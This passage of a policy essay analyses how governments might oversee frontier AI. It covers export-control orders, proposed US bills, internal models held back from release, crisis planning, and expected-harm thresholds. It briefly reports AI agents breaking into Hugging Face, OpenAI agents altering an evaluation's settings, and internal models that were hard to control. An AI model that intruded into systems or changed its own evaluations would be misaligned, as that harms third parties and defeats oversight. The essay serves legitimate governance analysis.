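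The system may not survive a legal challenge. Just Security argues that the order could not have created compulsory permits, because it invokes no law authorising them, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a "strained fit" for the Anthropic order. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Still, a company whose main product is offline may prefer to make a deal, because most lawsuits take longer than the 19 days Anthropic waited to get Fable 5 back.

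So "licensing" describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. It fits the whole system less well, because the system lacks an ordinary licence's published conditions and right of appeal, and does not cover open models or purely internal ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the harsher criticism that officials have built the worst kind of licensing system, one that acts after release and without agreed thresholds.

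The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests models, should conduct the reviews. Commerce would be able to restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding. An emergency order would go to congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These limits are sensible, but the proposal also requires a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which would stop the government from acting on a dangerous ability before anyone had used it. A repeatable test showing that the ability exists would be a better condition.

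California went to court instead, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state called the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This case has more public evidence behind it than the June orders did, because METR had published its findings on the break-in. A lawsuit also doesn't require a capability threshold or depend on whether the public could use the model. However, it comes after the damage, and it can make other developers more careful only if they expect to lose such cases.

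### What a law would have to reach

Amodei argued in June that governments should stop relying on transparency. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. Now that models plainly threatened computer security, he wanted AI regulated more like aircraft. Outside experts would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release or reverse it. Amodei thought official action was already at least a year behind the technology.

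He also wanted governments to prepare for job losses with better statistics, tax incentives for keeping staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take lower-paid work. He thought many people would need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. Starting with measures like statistics and wage insurance makes sense when nobody knows how large the losses will be, because they are useful even if the losses are modest.

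Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A capabilities overhang makes it especially hard for such laws to deal with abilities that someone discovers after a model's release, or that exist in a model the company never releases. The table compares the proposals' main features with these two cases.

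| Proposal | An ability discovered after release | A model never released |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Blocking power could help if it covers models already in use, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Depends on whether evaluations cover internal models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval has already happened, so the regulator would have to reopen it | A company that releases nothing needs no approval |
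| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers are liable for unintended actions whenever they occur | Government evaluators work inside companies and could see it |
| Amodei's proposal | The government could reverse the release | Tests cover automated research, but the blocking power is over deployment |

The SAFE AI Act does best on this test. Its evaluators would not have to wait for a company to announce a model, and its liability rule, which covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. However, the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. In those 18 months, models' time horizon would double five times at METR's latest doubling time of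 3.6 months, a 32-fold increase.

If a regulator approves a model for release after a test missed some of its abilities, the regulator may be slow to admit the mistake, and by then customers will depend on the model. Schiff's bill would be stronger if approval expired after a fixed period, or whenever someone published a much better scaffold. None of the proposals would let a regulator recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

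International agreements are less demanding. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Shared alerts could be valuable on their own, because an AI capability that one government's testers discover may already be in use elsewhere.

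### Models that only their developers can use

The release gap is the newest reason outsiders can't tell how advanced AI is. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Part of this delay is ordinary, because staff have to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Programmes that give security professionals early access have probably widened the gap since.

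On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. This is worrying, but the report relies on what employees told a journalist, and "far more powerful" could mean many things.

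METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic had reached about 1.9 times its earlier rate is better evidence. Faster progress also makes the same delay matter more. At that rate, two months bring as much progress as nearly four months did before. If a company holds a model back for six months while the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its staff could be using models that can handle tasks about three times as long as those the public's models can handle.

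AI also helps build its successors. The institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Code output is a poor measure of scientific progress, since a model can write code that nobody needs. But if internal models do speed up research, a company that stops releasing them can still pull further ahead.

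The case for holding a model back is that a developer can't yet make safeguards that nobody will get round, as Anthropic concedes, and that every new user might find an ability testers missed. A delay gives the developer time to improve its safeguards and defenders time to fix flaws. It's also reversible, whereas a developer can't undo harm that people have already done with a released model.

The opposing case starts from the fact that an unreleased model can still do harm. Anthropic itself made this point in reply to Axios. OpenAI reported, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, that five of its agents ran commands on its research computers in July and changed the settings of an evaluation. A spy could steal an internal model, or an employee could misuse it, and defenders would then face an attacker with better tools than any they had seen. Legislators and employers would meanwhile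 be planning around weaker models, and would have to adjust to several months of progress at once when the company released the model or a competitor matched it.

That last argument has a similar limit to the one against pausing AI progress. A sudden jump is harmful mainly if people could have used the earlier warning. A hospital could do little with access to a dangerous model, but it could do a lot if it knew that one existed and that critical security fixes now had to be installed within a day. A company can share that knowledge without releasing the model, by letting outsiders test its internal models and publishing the results. Holding a model back is hard to defend if the developer also keeps the ability secret, but disclosing it in this way makes the decision much easier to defend.

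Current American policy doesn't require it. The institute notes that the June order's early access applies to models a company plans to share, and that the export controls named two models and did not mention their successors. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, is largely invisible to the government.

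The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to include internal models, the president could require companies to hand over any new model that beats their previous best on the classified test, or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do. Compulsory access would give the government the most information, but each additional place that stores or can access a model gives thieves another target. Regular reports would be cheaper and could start sooner, though somebody would have to check them, since a company that tests its internal models carelessly would report low scores. All three would inform intelligence agencies, but the public and allied governments would learn nothing new unless officials also published a summary.

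### Preparing a response without predicting a date

A government could also put less effort into estimating when a danger will arrive and more into finding out whether it could respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method, which defence planners already use. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as ordering a company to shut down a model, rather than something an AI can do.

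Governments have been criticised for ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate symptomless spread, one of the main difficulties of COVID-19. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from AI.

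In the first of the proposed method's three steps, planners collect scenarios in four classes: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To avoid collecting only familiar scenarios, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario with each of the eight combinations. American planners once skewed a national list of capabilities by deriving it from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

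They then judge whether each government capability would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could substitute for it. They also score its effectiveness and its harm to third parties, each from 1 to 3. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least moderately effective and does not seriously harm third parties.

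In a small trial, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They did less well when only decisive measures counted. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control. These findings are very tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did so itself instead of using a panel of outside experts.

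The Fable 5 episode shows how such an exercise might help. Officials who had rehearsed the discovery of a jailbreak in a popular model would have had to decide beforehand who could order the model's withdrawal, what evidence they needed and whether an instruction to cut off foreign nationals was workable. They could have decided all of this without forecasting when a jailbreak would appear.

The method still relies on a forecast, though, because counting scenarios equally in effect assumes that they are equally likely. Suppose one capability helps in six scenarios and another helps in two different ones. An equal count favours the first. But if each of those two scenarios is ten times as likely as each of the six, the second capability is worth more than three times as much. Mengesha and colleagues allow planners to add such weights but prefer to leave them out, because they distrust the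 estimates. That is reasonable for cheap measures that help in many scenarios, but a government deciding whether to spend billions on vaccine factories will still have to judge how likely it is to need them.

### One threshold for every company

Planners also need to know when to act, but each company defines danger in its own way. Only OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks had a threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview appeared, because Anthropic had dropped hacking from its framework in February 2026. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, though its policy did not require it to. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could check, based on expected harm, the average damage a model would add in a year.

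For each type of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. Planners multiply this difference by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, since people can copy them and remove their safeguards.

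In an invented example, criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $50 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the total rises by $62.5 million to $112.5 million. If vetting users cuts the exposure factor to 0.02, the increase is $1.25 million.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would cause an extra $67.9 billion of cybercrime damage a year. They compare this with the $1 billion figure that California's SB 53 uses in defining catastrophic risk. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to get below that figure. The researchers conclude that the only clearly acceptable option in June 2026 was to keep such a model inside the company.

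These numbers are much less certain than they look. The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone means the extra damage could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the remaining inputs themselves. They assume that AI gives defenders no help, although nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes against which defenders may already use AI well. The $1 billion in the Californian law is also for a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total for a great many mostly small ones.

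They partly answer this by showing that the total stays far above $1 billion even if AI defences stop three-quarters of the extra common crime. Their conclusion about public access therefore does not depend much on this one assumption. Their conclusion about internal use is weaker, because the calculation covers only people misusing AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not following a criminal's instructions, so the total leaves out this sort of harm.

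The most important missing inputs are measurements of how well safeguards work. Nobody outside the companies knows how often impostors pass their identity checks, how often misuse escapes their monitoring, or how likely the model weights are to be stolen. Independent auditors could measure some of these within months, and a government with powers of inspection could require this. Until then, if a company claims that its vetted-access programme removes 98.5% of the exposure, nobody can show that the claim is wrong.

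Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed trigger on a capability test rather than the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have met this condition in April. The rule is clear and outsiders can check it, but the result depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so two equally capable models could easily get different results. The test also doesn't account for attackers who spend more or have a better scaffold. The trigger would need more attempts, and a new test whenever elicitation improves.

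For biological weapons, they could not calculate a figure. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide a reliable number of attempts, an observed success rate or a typical amount of damage. Experts can estimate the chance of completing each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real cases. There is also no biological equivalent of AISI's simulated network that tests the whole process. They suggest concentrating on the physical stages, because models already do well at planning. If AI raised the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 100%, a plot's chance of success might rise only from one in a million to two in a million. A sharp rise in success at the physical stages would be a much more serious warning.

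Their threshold for automated AI research is based on the pace of AI progress, not on an estimate of harm. It applies if a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months, a standard they derived from language that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already adopted. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is well short of that. A regulator using this threshold would therefore not have acted in November, and could have acted only after three months of fivefold progress, equivalent to 15 months at the old pace.
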